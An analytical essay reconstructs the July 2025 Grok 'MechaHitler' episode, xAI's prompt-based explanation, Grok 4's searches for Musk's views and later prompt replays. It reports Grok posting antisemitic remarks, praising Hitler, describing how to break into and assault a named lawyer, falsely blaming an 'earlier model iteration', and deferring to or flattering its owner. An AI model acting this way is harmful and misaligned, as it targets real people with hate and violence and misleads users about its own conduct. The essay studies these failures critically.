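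The provocation came from a troll account on X under the name Cindy Steinberg, which called children killed in the floods at a Christian summer camp "future fascists". In a reply about a screenshot of a woman, Grok identified her as Steinberg, accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children and added, "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say." The phrase comes from an antisemitic meme about Jewish surnames. Grok had also misidentified the woman. The screenshot appears to come from a video that NPR found on TikTok from as early as 2021, and the account Grok tagged seems to have had no connection to her.

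When users asked what it meant by the remark, Grok made a false generalization about Jews and left-wing extremism and presented it as a pattern that people notice. Other users pointed out that it had misidentified the woman. CBS News reports that Grok acknowledged the error several times but went on making antisemitic comments about Steinberg, sometimes later in the same conversation. In May, too, the replies had continued after Grok admitted a mistake.

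Andrew Torba, founder of Gab, a social network popular with extremists, then shared Grok's replies approvingly. Under his post, a user asked Grok which 20th-century figure would be "best suited to deal with this problem", meaning Jews. Grok named Adolf Hitler. When another user asked why Hitler would be effective, Grok described and recommended the methods of the Holocaust, including camps. Elsewhere, according to NPR, neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into calling for a second Holocaust.

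The name "MechaHitler" comes from the Wolfenstein video games, where Hitler appears in a mechanical suit. The Forward's *Calling itself ‘MechaHitler,’ Elon Musk’s AI tool spreads antisemitic conspiracies* places it late in the sequence, after the Steinberg replies. A user seems to have supplied the name in at least one case. thezvi discusses a reply in which Grok apparently had to choose between "MechaHitler" and "Gigajew", and considers it only "a bit of a stretch" to say that Grok proclaimed itself MechaHitler. Grok could have declined both names or picked the other one, but it embraced MechaHitler and boasted of being built for "maximum based output". Saeedy writes that Grok used the name for itself repeatedly. Once the first such reply had spread, other users could ask about it and Grok could find it when searching X, which may be enough to explain the repetitions.

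Users prompted Grok to post violent fantasies about Will Stancil, a Minnesota attorney who often argues about politics on X. One user asked how to break into Stancil's house, and Grok listed tools and used the times of his recent posts to estimate when he would be asleep. The same user asked about sexually assaulting him, Grok went along with it, and more users joined in. Stancil described "hundreds and hundreds" of posts about breaking into his home, raping him and disposing of his body. A chatbot with working safeguards would have refused these requests, but Grok published its answers under its own name, and Stancil was among the people who saw them.

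Grok also posted abuse about politicians in other languages. Value the Markets' *Musk's AI company scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* cites a Turkish news channel's report that Grok posted vulgarities about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. A court ordered a ban on Grok over the posts the next day. Grok also abused Polish politicians, and Poland planned to complain to the European Commission. The English-language coverage mostly leaves out what users had asked Grok, so it is hard to tell how much of the abuse users requested.

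On Wednesday, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". That description fits the Stancil posts well but the praise of Hitler less well, because although the question invited an extreme answer, Grok itself named Hitler and added the enthusiasm. It hardly fits the remark about Steinberg's surname, which Grok brought up before users asked about it. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) likewise reports that some Nazi references were unprompted.

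Users may still have shaped posts that were labelled "unprompted". Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* applies the label to posts that mentioned Steinberg. In its example, Grok wrote that Hitler would "spot the pattern and handle it decisively", which matches Grok's answer to the question under Torba's post. Grok may have brought up Steinberg by itself there, but a user had set up the reference to Hitler. Users can also hide instructions in a message where readers won't see them, as thezvi warned, so a screenshot of a question and its answer may not show everything the model received.

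### What the screenshots leave out

The posts that became famous were a selection of the worst, because anyone on X could question Grok as often as they liked and users rarely shared the dull answers. According to The Daily Dot, people began posting other strange replies, some dating back to July 5, after the Steinberg exchange drew attention. So the number of screenshots in circulation rose partly because more people were looking for them.

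Axios reported that Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council, an immigrant advocacy group, said Grok had used the phrase "every damn time" hundreds of times and that this wasn't new. If so, the July 8 update didn't introduce the phrase, although it may have made Grok much more likely to elaborate on it.

No public count shows what share of Grok's replies that day were hateful. Anna Salamon, whom thezvi quotes, spent ten minutes scanning and found nothing that seemed as bad as "proclaiming itself MechaHitler". That is weak evidence, particularly when X was deleting posts, but most people who tagged Grok on Tuesday probably got an ordinary answer. The episode was still serious, because a bot that answers in public shouldn't recommend the Holocaust, however hard users try to make it, and Stancil's count alone is too high for these to have been a few isolated replies.

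### The private app behaved normally

Only the public bot seems to have gone wrong. On July 9, thezvi wrote that, by all reports so far, the Grok in the private tab "did not go insane". xAI later said the problem hadn't affected any other service using its models.

This contrast suggests a cause specific to the reply bot rather than the model's weights. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the two products were used under different conditions. The private app wasn't replying beneath a neo-Nazi's post, and people trying to provoke Grok had more to gain from a public reply. An offensive answer in a private chat would also have gone unnoticed unless the user shared it. A proper comparison would have given the app, with its usual prompt, the same threads and questions.

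### The shutdown

At about 6 p.m. Eastern on Tuesday, Grok called its praise of Hitler "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration" and wrote that it condemned Nazism "As Grok 3". This explanation was almost certainly invented, because Grok 4 wasn't due until the following night and so the same model had very likely written both the praise and the condemnation.

xAI gives 6:13 p.m. as the time when it disabled the bot. Text seems to have stopped before images did. An article in The Verge, *Grok stops posting text after flood of antisemitism and Hitler praise*, quotes the company's 7:01 p.m. statement and describes Grok as still responding to users with pictures. In the statement, xAI wrote that it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", without explaining how.

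When that article appeared, the line about politically incorrect claims was still in the published prompt. xAI removed it later that night, according to the GitHub logs Saeedy consulted. Grok had already stopped answering in text, so no one could tell from the deletion whether the line had been responsible. Four days later, xAI blamed other instructions.

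## 12 July 2025: xAI's explanation and the evidence against it

xAI explained the July 8 posts late on the night of Friday, July 11, in California, when it was already July 12 on the East Coast. The explanation appeared as a series of posts from the @grok account and opened with an apology for "horrific behavior". Grok's own accounts of its conduct are mostly guesses, so it matters who wrote this one. Maginative, a technology news site, judged that it came from the company and not the chatbot. The precise times and the descriptions of internal tests point the same way.

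In May, xAI had not published the offending text. In July it published the instructions it blamed, the hours when they were live and an account of how they had affected the bot. It traced the problem to "a code path upstream of the @grok bot", which it called "independent of the underlying language model". The old code is a plausible trigger, but it is much harder to believe that the model had no part in the result.

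### The instructions that came back

According to xAI, the July 7 code update unintentionally appended a block of deprecated instructions, meaning ones that were no longer supposed to be in use. In the earlier example of a bot that mentions tea, nobody would have typed the tea sentence again. The program that assembles the prompt would have added it from an old file, and the model would have processed it like any other instruction.

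The block had eleven lines. Several were harmless, such as those against giving links or promising to do things for users. One described Grok as "maximally based and truth seeking". Another repeated the "extremely skeptical" wording that was also in the prompt xAI published in May. xAI blamed three of the eleven:

- Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its response.
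- It should reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and not repeat information from the original post.

The 16 hours in the statement run from the update to 3:13 p.m. Pacific on July 8, when xAI disabled the bot, so the old instructions apparently stayed in place until then. xAI staff had noticed bad replies that morning, but Grok kept posting for at least three more hours.

### How mild instructions could produce extremist replies

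None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and a developer might want any of them in a chatbot for a jokey social network. If the lines caused the extremist outputs, they did so in combination with users' posts.

Suppose, in a hypothetical thread, that someone complains that immigrants from a neighboring country have ruined the town. Three followers add insults, and a fourth tags Grok and asks who could deal with the problem. All five posts go into the model's input. With an ordinary prompt, post-training should make Grok likely to respond with a correction or a refusal.

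The line about offending people makes a correction less likely, because a correction is what a "politically correct" person would write. This older line also sets no limit on the offense, whereas the instruction xAI published on July 6 at least required politically incorrect claims to be well substantiated.

According to xAI, the line about tone caused Grok to put consistency with earlier posts, "including any unsavory posts", ahead of answering responsibly or refusing. The line makes sense when a thread is in Portuguese or consists of puns, but it covers context as well as tone, and in this thread both express contempt for a group of people.

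The line about replying like a human may be the most harmful of the three. People who reply under a post like this one mostly agree with it, so the typical human reply is another insult. The ban on repetition means Grok can't just echo the post and has to add something, which in a thread full of insults is most likely a harsher insult or a name. xAI gave less detail, but it wrote that the lines could lead Grok to express "unethical or controversial opinions to engage the user".

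Grok's answer then becomes part of the thread. When the next user asks a follow-up question, the model's input includes its own insult and everyone else's, along with an instruction to reflect the tone. This fits the exchange under Andrew Torba's post, where Grok named Hitler in answer to one user and then recommended Hitler's methods in answer to another.

There is independent evidence that Grok copies the tone of the people it talks to. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million posts from conversations with the bot between March and October 2025 for *@GrokSet*. An automated detector flagged 366 of Grok's replies (0.09%) as toxic, and three people read all 366 to see what had led to each. Few were unprompted. Some users had asked Grok to play a character, and others had been hostile or profane and Grok had replied in the same tone. One user swore at Grok while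 asking why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water, and Grok swore repeatedly while correctly explaining what heat does to muscle proteins.

That reply copied the user's manner but kept the facts straight, whereas on July 8 Grok also adopted the beliefs of the users it was talking with. The dataset can't show how often that happened. The detector found no threats or attacks on identity groups across seven months, even though that period included the praise of Hitler and the posts about Will Stancil. This is presumably because X had deleted many of the worst replies before the researchers collected them. Migliarini and colleagues therefore treat their rate as a lower bound. The flagged replies also come from a period far longer than 16 hours, so Grok's mirroring of users probably didn't depend on this one update.

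### What removing one line at a time can show

xAI "conducted multiple ablations and experiments" to find the instruction lines responsible. Running the same threads with and without a given line may provide better evidence than outside critics had, since they could only compare dates and screenshots. But testing lines one by one can mislead when several lines produce an effect in combination.

In this invented example, a tester tries all eight on/off combinations of the three blamed lines and counts the extremist replies to 1,000 hostile threads. Every number in the table is made up.

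| "Not afraid to offend" | Reflect the tone | Engaging human | Extremist replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | 2 |
| on | off | off | 2 |
| off | on | off | 2 |
| off | off | on | 2 |
| on | on | off | 80 |
| on | off | on | 2 |
| off | on | on | 2 |
| on | on | on | 80 |

If a tester starts with all three lines and removes each one separately, the count falls from 80 to 2 without the line about offending, falls to 2 without the line about tone, and stays at 80 without the line about replying like a human. Each of the first two lines then seems to account for 78 replies, which makes 156, although there were only 80 to explain. If the tester instead starts with an empty prompt and adds each line separately, the count does not change, so all three lines look safe.

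Only the full table gives the right answer. To measure how much two lines do jointly, the tester takes the count with both, subtracts the count with each one alone and adds back the count with neither:

80 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 78

So the whole increase comes from the combination. The opposite error is also possible. If either line alone were enough to produce 80 extremist replies, a tester who removed only one at a time would still get 80 and wrongly conclude that neither line causes them.

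xAI may well have tested combinations. But the real block had eleven lines, which makes 11 single removals, 55 possible pairs and 2,048 combinations in all, before counting the rest of the prompt. The company didn't publish how often Grok went wrong with or without each line, which threads it used, or whether the three lines were harmful separately or only together. A reader can't tell whether removing the line about tone prevented nearly all of the bad replies or a tenth of them.

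xAI's check on its repair has a similar weakness. The company simulated the posts and threads "that had triggered the undesired responses" and confirmed that the problem was gone. That was worth doing, but new threads would have been a harder test, since trolls don't limit themselves to what worked last time.

The most important missing experiment is to give a competitor's chatbot the same eleven lines and the same threads. If that chatbot refused to praise Hitler, Grok's weights would have been part of the cause, even if the appended lines were the only thing that changed on July 8. An ablation on Grok alone can't show this, because the weights are the same in every run.

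Ian Bicking made this objection before xAI published its explanation. In remarks quoted by Willison, he called it "very credulous" to blame a prompt update, because a small edit to the prompt can't push other models into Nazism. He added that if the edit did unlock the behavior, it showed how loosely xAI approached safety. thezvi was also very confident that the "politically incorrect" line wouldn't have had this effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Google's Gemini. Both were discussing the July 6 instructions. The appended block of old instructions goes further in the same direction, so their confidence doesn't fully apply to it. But Bicking's second point does, because a public chatbot shouldn't recommend the Holocaust even when its prompt includes "not afraid to offend".

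### Replies that the update doesn't explain

Grok's claim about Jewish executives in Hollywood came 49 hours before the code update. MobileSyrup, a Canadian technology site, described an earlier reply in the same thread as incendiary and noted how vague the post that prompted it was. By July 6 Grok had also answered a question about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein in the first person, as though it were Musk. The Daily Dot reproduces a post from that day in which a baffled user asks why. The old instructions had nothing to do with these replies unless they were reaching the bot before July 7, in which case xAI's timeline is wrong.

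The earlier replies don't strictly contradict xAI, whose statement covers "what happened on July 8th". In the Hollywood thread, Grok presented a conspiracy theory partly as the view of unnamed critics, whereas on July 8 it recommended genocide in its own voice. The update could have caused that escalation. But the earlier replies do count against the idea that removing the old code was enough, because deleting the appended lines would only have restored the bot of July 7, which already had a problem.

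The historian Angus Johnston rejected xAI's explanation on different grounds. According to Samaa TV, he said that one of the most widely shared antisemitic exchanges was "initiated by Grok with no previous bigoted posting". He seems to mean the exchange in which Grok remarked on the surname Steinberg. The technology blogger Gruber (2025) quotes a Gizmodo report that the user had simply asked "who is this lady?" about a photo. That question gave Grok little tone to mirror, though the photo's caption would also have been in its input.

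Johnston's objection counts against part of xAI's account. The mechanism xAI described depended on hate speech "in the same X thread", and a question about a photo doesn't contain any. But Grok could have found hostile material elsewhere. CBS News reports that users noticed Grok apparently drawing on far-right troll accounts. If a search for the woman in the photo returned posts sneering at the name Steinberg, Grok had a hostile tone to copy even if nobody in the thread had used one.

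This reply also fits one of the eight lines that xAI didn't blame, which told Grok to mention any "news, backstory, or world event" related to the post. Asked who a woman was, Grok brought up the Texas floods and the troll's comments on them. Another of the eight required Grok to make clear when it was guessing, which it evidently didn't do when it misidentified her. So the appended block could have contributed to the Steinberg reply, but in a way that xAI didn't describe.

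### The unpublished line and the tests before release

On July 10, Willison guessed that the July 6 instructions about biased media and politically incorrect claims had caused the problem. Many others had blamed the same edit because it was the one they could see. Two days later, Willison added a correction saying that xAI was blaming different instructions, including a line about not being afraid to offend that appeared nowhere in the published history of Grok's prompts.

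This may have an innocent explanation. xAI may have retired the line before it began publishing prompts in May, or the line may have belonged to a part of the system that xAI didn't publish, such as the first pass, in which the bot analyzes the thread before writing. xAI wrote that the old instructions affected how the bot "interpreted X users' posts", which sounds like the first pass, but an order to reply like a human sounds more like the second.

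Still, the public copy of Grok's instructions lacked the text that apparently mattered most, so outsiders have only xAI's word for what the instructions were and when they were live. Willison called xAI's manual process for updating that copy "clearly not adequate for the job", a fair criticism given the omission. xAI was also a little careless about the wording, since its statement quotes an instruction to "follow the tone and context" that doesn't appear in its own list.

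xAI's description of its testing raises more doubts. The company wrote that it evaluates each new model by itself and then again after connecting it to the reply bot. The second round includes red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior, and trials of the prompt "against the distribution of personas on X". That distribution certainly includes neo-Nazis and trolls.

xAI's statement leaves open whether it skipped these tests on the July 7 update or ran them and they missed the problem. Skipping them seems more likely, because the engineers thought they were changing code, not Grok's instructions, and may have seen no reason to test its opinions. An end-to-end test would have been useful because it runs the whole system, so the input would have included the appended lines whether or not anyone knew about them.

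Tests can also miss a rare failure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one hostile thread in a thousand draws an extremist reply. The chance that a test on 500 such threads finds nothing is

0.999^500 ≈ 0.61

or about 61%. Users on X had far more attempts than that, and some of them were trying hard. A rare failure would therefore be a fair excuse for a good test that came up empty. But xAI didn't report running one on this update, and it listed new "pre-release processes" among its remedies, so it evidently considered the old ones insufficient.

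### Other changes in the same week

In its statement, xAI attributes everything to one update, but eWeek reported several updates to Grok's prompts between Sunday and Tuesday. The best documented is the edit published on July 6, which, according to the observer Wyatt Walls, removed warnings about trusting X posts and search results.

The July 6 edit, which removed the warnings to distrust users' posts, is compatible with xAI's account and would make it more convincing. If Grok was told to reflect what users posted and was no longer warned to distrust it, hostile posts had two ways to influence its answers. xAI's ablations could easily have missed this, because they tested the effect of removing lines and the warnings were already gone. A better test would be to restore the warnings, leave the old instructions in and see whether Grok still praised Hitler. If it didn't, the July 6 edit was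 as much a cause as the code update. That would be more embarrassing for xAI, because it made the July 6 edit on purpose.

The instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims was also in the published prompt throughout the 16 hours, but xAI mentioned neither the instruction nor its deletion in its statement.

Retrieval is compatible with xAI's account too. The company wrote that the old code made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", which could cover posts found by search as well as posts in the thread. thezvi pointed out that if Grok relies on a handful of sources, whoever controls them controls the answer. Such reliance could explain the partisan replies of July 6, which drew mostly on the Heritage Foundation. Retrieval can also cause a bad reply to recur after its original cause is gone. In a July 15 post quoted by Willison, xAI acknowledged that the newly released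 Grok 4 had given its surname as "MechaHitler" when asked, because it searched the web and found the meme, though this doesn't explain why Grok first embraced the name.

Unannounced training would contradict xAI's claim that the cause was independent of the model, because it would change the weights. Several people suspected it. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, considered a shift in training a more likely cause than a system prompt. Messing said developers would normally prevent hateful replies in post-training or with a filter, and that relying on a line in the prompt would be "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". Messing was more doubtful about the theory that Grok had gradually absorbed hatred from X. A gradual drift also wouldn't explain a sudden change.

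Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* recounts speculation that xAI had trained Grok on the "politically incorrect" statements Musk had collected from users in June. Some people quoted by thezvi suggested emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow material produces broadly harmful behavior. According to Value the Markets, Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, thought xAI had quietly launched Grok 4 on X before announcing it. Walls suspected the same because Grok had replied about Epstein in Musk's voice. Grok 4 turned out to search for Musk's opinions when asked for its own, so the reply could have been an early sign of that behavior.

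If the reply about Epstein shows that Grok 4 was already running by July 6, its early launch can't explain why Grok began praising Hitler two days later. Ringer expected that a real fix would probably require retraining, but the bot was back within days, and Engadget found it rebuffing trolls who wanted MechaHitler to return. This quick recovery fits a change of instructions better than a change of model, though a new filter on Grok's posts could have helped. The private app behaved normally, which is also some evidence against a change to the shared model.

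A modified version of this theory is harder to dismiss. xAI may have retrained Grok in late June or early July in a way that made it easier to push toward extremism, though this wasn't obvious until the old instructions were added. This would fit Musk's July 4 announcement, the replies of that weekend and the sudden deterioration on Tuesday. xAI's first statement, on the evening of July 8, referred to updating the model "where training could be improved", according to Axios. Four days later, the company no longer blamed the model. Outsiders can't settle this because, as The Decoder pointed out, xAI has published its prompts but very little about Grok's training data or how it shapes the model's behavior.

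Most likely, the update triggered the outputs, as xAI claimed, and the July 6 edit and inadequate safety training had already made Grok more susceptible to extremist prompts. It is unclear whether xAI had also changed the model's weights that summer. The evidence for a change is circumstantial, and Grok could already have been prone to going along with extremists for months.

### Musk's explanations

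Musk gave several explanations, and they don't all agree with xAI's. The first, on July 9, was that Grok had been too compliant. This fits the instructions to mirror and engage users, though it puts more of the blame on users than xAI's statement does. Messing thought the explanation had some merit, since no developer can fully guard a model against manipulation, but doubted that it accounted for all of the pro-Nazi replies.

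Musk then blamed "a system prompt regression", according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler*. A regression is a fault that an update introduces into software that used to work, so the remark matches xAI's story about deprecated code. Musk made it at least a day before xAI told that story in full. This counts slightly in the company's favor, since it makes it less likely that xAI invented the story at the last minute.

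On July 12, however, Musk wrote that it was "surprisingly hard" to keep Grok from being either too left-wing or MechaHitler. He wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve this with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The foundation model is the model before post-training. In the same post, quoted by Maginative, Musk promised that xAI's next foundation model would be much better.

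This is hard to reconcile with a statement, published at almost the same time, that the model was not at fault. If eleven stray lines had been the whole problem, deleting them would have fixed it, and Musk wouldn't have needed to spend hours on the prompt. However, he may have been thinking mainly of his older complaint about Grok's politics. The next day he wrote that the internet held a "vast mountain" of left-wing nonsense, a much smaller one of right-wing nonsense and not much in between.

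Musk had named MechaHitler as one of the two outcomes he was trying to avoid, and had put at least some of the blame on what the model learned in training. He also described a practical difficulty that xAI's statement omits. A bad instruction is easy to delete once someone has found it, but Musk had tried for several hours without success to write an instruction that would move Grok's politics a little to the right and no further.

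## July to September 2025: new instructions and tests of the old ones

xAI released Grok 4 on the night of July 9, 2025, a day after the reply bot had praised Hitler. By July 13, users had found two faults in the new model. It looked up Musk's opinions when they asked for its own, and it gave its surname as "Hitler". No line in its system prompt called for either, yet xAI dealt with both by adding lines. That September, The New York Times tested how much such lines accomplish by running xAI's old prompts again.

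### Grok 4 looks up Musk's opinion

Grok 4 writes working notes and can run searches before it answers. Earlier versions could also search, but according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, xAI trained Grok 4, unlike Grok 3, to use certain tools.

The data scientist Jeremy Howard asked Grok 4 which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, and demanded a one-word answer. While it worked, a caption appeared that read "Considering Elon Musk's views". Gizmodo reports that Grok went through 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages and then answered "Israel". Willison (2025), in *Grok*, got the same answer on the first attempt and published the notes, which show how the model got there:

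1. Grok wrote that it had no personal opinions but was built to seek truth.
2. It noted that the topic was controversial and that a search might help.
3. It searched the web for Musk's stance, then searched X for posts by Musk that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. Its reason was that his stance "could provide context, given his influence".
4. The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts, which became part of the model's input.
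5. It answered "Israel".

Willison had Grok print its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool. Neither mentioned Musk, but the prompt identified the model as Grok 4, built by xAI. Willison guessed that because the model had also learned that Musk owns xAI, it looked for Musk's views when asked for its own. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes a note that supports this: "As Grok, built by xAI, alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered". Four days after Willison's post, xAI gave the same explanation.

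The prompt probably contributed to step 2, because it told Grok to search for a range of sources on controversial questions. In another user's run, Grok cited those guidelines but searched for its own past statements instead of Musk's, and answered "Palestine". Two runs are weak evidence, but they suggest that Grok's position on a highly disputed political question could depend on whose statements it searched for.

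The searches for Musk depended heavily on how the question was worded. When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ran five searches and produced a table of arguments for each side, although he had asked for a one-word answer. Grok also didn't search for Musk's views on every topic. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) notes that a question about the best type of mango didn't trigger a search for his posts. AFP, in a report carried by SpaceDaily, found the same for most of its test questions.

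AFP also asked Grok whom it supported for mayor of New York. Grok checked the polls and then Musk's recent posts, which didn't mention the race. It still judged the candidates by their fit with Musk, noting that Zohran Mamdani's plan for a $30 minimum wage "could conflict with Elon's vision". Grok was therefore trying to agree with Musk even when it found no stated view to copy, by estimating what he would think.

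In Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025), Mike Masnick called the searches "deliberate deception", citing a security researcher who thought Grok had tried to hide them. This seems wrong, because anyone who expanded the notes could read the searches, even though the one-word answer didn't show its sources. A company that wanted its chatbot to follow its owner secretly is unlikely to have left them visible. Willison thought there was a good chance that the behavior was unintended. Grok's accounts of itself were usually unreliable, but it was probably right when it told AFP that it had no instructions to consult Musk.

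### The surname

On July 13, Riley Goodside posted a screenshot of Grok 4 Heavy, the $300-a-month version, responding to a request to give only its surname. Tech Edition's *Grok chatbot now barred from referencing Elon Musk or calling itself Hitler* (2025) reports that it answered "Hitler". Other users consistently got the same answer.

According to xAI, Grok has no surname, so it searched the internet for one when asked. Articles and jokes about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" were widespread online that week. The search added the meme to the model's input, and the model gave the name as its own. Goodside had also asked for a surname and nothing else, which left little room for an explanation.

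Only xAI has described the search step, but the dates support its account. The name became attached to Grok on July 8, the day before Grok 4 came out. That was almost certainly too late for the model to have learned the name in training, so the name very likely came from the input. A search would also explain why the answers were consistent, because the same results would come up each time.

Grok 4 Heavy runs several copies of the model in parallel and compares their findings before answering, which should have made it more reliable. But this comparison won't catch an error that all the copies have taken from the same search results.

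Within days, and without any retraining, a new model was drawing on online material about the earlier model's failure. X had deleted many of the July 8 posts, but the name remained in news articles that quoted them and in jokes about them. Goodside's screenshot then led to more articles linking Grok with Hitler, which later searches could also return.

### The repairs of July 15

xAI's first response to the Musk searches was a comment in the prompt file, which The Decoder spotted on July 13. In it, xAI wrote that Grok shouldn't form preferences from its developers' public statements, that this wasn't "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI", and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". Only a day earlier, the company had called the cause of the July 8 posts independent of the model. This time it acknowledged that the model needed fixing.

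In the meantime, xAI relied on more instructions. Willison (2025) found two edits on July 15, in separate files. One added a sentence requiring that Grok's responses "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or "past Grok". In the other, xAI wrote that for questions about Grok's identity, behavior or preferences, "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be ...", and Grok should "represent the identity you already know" and avoid searching. xAI later appended "even when asked", presumably because users could get around the ban by requesting a search.

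The second edit addresses the surname problem at the right step, since a model that doesn't search for its name won't find the meme. But the edit covers far more than surnames. If a user asks Grok 4 whether Grok praised Hitler on July 8, the instruction applies because the question is about its behavior. The accurate answer is in news reports and xAI's own posts. The model is instructed not to trust the reports and not to search, even though its training presumably ended before the event. The edit could therefore easily cause false answers about Grok other than the one it was added to prevent.

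*Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) reproduces a Grok 4 prompt from xAI's GitHub page that includes this edit. The prompt also tells Grok to reject any "inappropriate or vulgar prior interactions produced by Grok" that turn up in searches, and lets it ignore a user's demand for a certain format on subjective political questions, which would cover Howard's one-word question. This copy doesn't contain the sentence about independent analysis, so the two repairs may not have been applied to the same products. That sentence also didn't end Grok's deference to Musk, since users caught it flattering him extravagantly in November.

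The same day, xAI restored the instruction not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, a week after deleting it from the reply bot's prompt. The private assistant had kept the instruction throughout that week. Willison had found it in Grok 4's prompt on July 11 and was surprised. Restoring it was consistent with xAI's ablation of July 12, in which the company attributed the extremist outputs to other lines, but it also relied on that finding being correct.

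### The New York Times replays the old prompts

By September, xAI had published enough versions of Grok's prompt for outsiders to compare them. The New York Times took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organization at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through the API, using system prompts from different dates. WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) says the study covered thousands of answers. That is about fifty or more per question across all the prompts. Repeating the questions helps even out chance variation between runs.

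The table combines the edits with the findings reported by The Decoder, FlowingData and Heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"*.

| Prompt | What xAI had changed | What the replay found |
|---|---|---|
| May 16 | First published version | Declined to say whether left or right had been more violent |
| July 6 | Added the "politically incorrect" instruction | Named the left as more violent |
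| After the July 8 posts | Deleted that instruction | Answers moved sharply left |
| July 11 | Told Grok to be more independent and not "blindly trust" mainstream media | More than half of answers had moved right, about a third left |

One edit to the prompt changed Grok's answer to the question about political violence. With the May prompt, Grok wrote that it couldn't say which side had been more violent since 2016 "without neutral statistics". With the July 6 prompt, it answered that "the left has been associated with more violent incidents". This is false, and it is the opposite of the correct answer that Musk had criticized in June. The July 6 prompt allowed politically incorrect claims only if they were well substantiated, and Grok made one without meeting that condition.

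Another edit seems to have had the effect Musk wanted. After Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk promised to "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's main concerns.

Across all 41 questions, the edits were much less accurate. The answers that had moved right by July 11 were mainly about government and the economy, while most of those that had moved left were about social issues such as abortion and discrimination. Musk had complained that Grok was too "woke", a word that mostly refers to social issues, so the edits moved many of the answers he probably cared about in the wrong direction. Heise adds that the gap between subject areas grew.

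The totals are weak evidence of an overall push to the right. The published description is consistent with 22 answers moving right, 14 moving left and five staying where they were. On those numbers, if a coin toss had decided the direction of each of the 36 changes, at least 22 would have gone right about 12% of the time. The split by subject is better evidence that the prompts had a real effect, because chance wouldn't normally move economic answers one way and social answers the other.

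It is unclear why the social answers moved left. None of the quoted instructions names a party or a policy, so the model has to infer what "politically incorrect" or "independent" implies for abortion or taxes, and it may have learned different associations for each. Small differences in wording also seem to matter. The May prompt already contained a warning against blind deference to mainstream media, in almost the same words as the July 11 version, yet the answers differed on most questions. Other parts of the prompt had also changed, so the small differences between these two warnings may not be the cause. But it would be very hard to predict the result by comparing the two prompts.

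Grok's answers also changed a lot within five days in July. According to The Decoder, the July 8 version described the number of genders as "potentially infinite", but by July 11 Grok called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two.

The Times also tested a version sold to businesses without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini, which shows that the slant didn't come from the weights alone. The Decoder concludes that the slant in the public Grok resulted from "deliberate editorial choices". That is a fair description of the answers that moved right, but it fits poorly with the third that moved left, unless xAI wanted that shift as well.

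### What the replay leaves out

The Times's experiment is useful because it changes the prompt's wording and keeps the questions the same, whereas on X the prompt, the searches and the weights could all change at once. If every prompt runs on the same model, a consistent difference between the answers must come from the prompts. The experiment therefore shows that edits like xAI's were enough to shift Grok's politics, but not that they were the only cause.

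The live bot didn't always match the replay. In June, while the May prompt was presumably still in use, Grok correctly answered the violence question on X. In the replay, Grok with the May prompt declined to answer because it lacked statistics. The live bot's ability to search for statistics may explain the difference, as may the phrasing of the question. Techdirt reported that on the weekend of July 12, a user complained to Musk that the latest Grok attributed more political violence to right-wing extremists than to left-wing groups. So Grok wasn't consistently giving the false answer on X that the July 6 prompt had produced in the replay.

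The live bot also switched from Grok 3 to Grok 4 in this period. Running all the prompts on one model is the right way to isolate their effect, but it would miss any effect of the new model.

The replay is least informative about the May and July episodes because it used published prompts, which include neither the May 14 edit nor the old instructions that returned on July 7. The date on a published prompt also isn't necessarily the date it took effect.

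Even with the right prompt text, survey questions would be a poor test of what happened on July 8. xAI said Grok went wrong by copying the tone of hostile threads, and survey questions are asked outside such threads. With the same prompt, Grok could give moderate answers to all 41 questions and still praise Hitler under a neo-Nazi's post. According to The Decoder's timeline, Grok praised Hitler "after being told to be 'politically incorrect'". That order of events is right, but the Times's experiment isn't evidence that the instruction caused the praise. Testing that would require replaying the July 8 threads with and without the instruction.

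The Times's questions also gave no sign of the asker's politics, whereas users on X often reveal theirs before asking anything. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested whether that matters, using 7,500 conversations with six companies' systems. Scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity in small talk, then asked about a topic. On abortion, Grok 3 went along with both conservatives and liberals, while the newer of the two Grok versions tested went along with conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. The Times found that Grok's answers on abortion had moved left, but a user who had revealed conservative politics might have received a quite different answer to the same question.

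### Detecting an edit from outside

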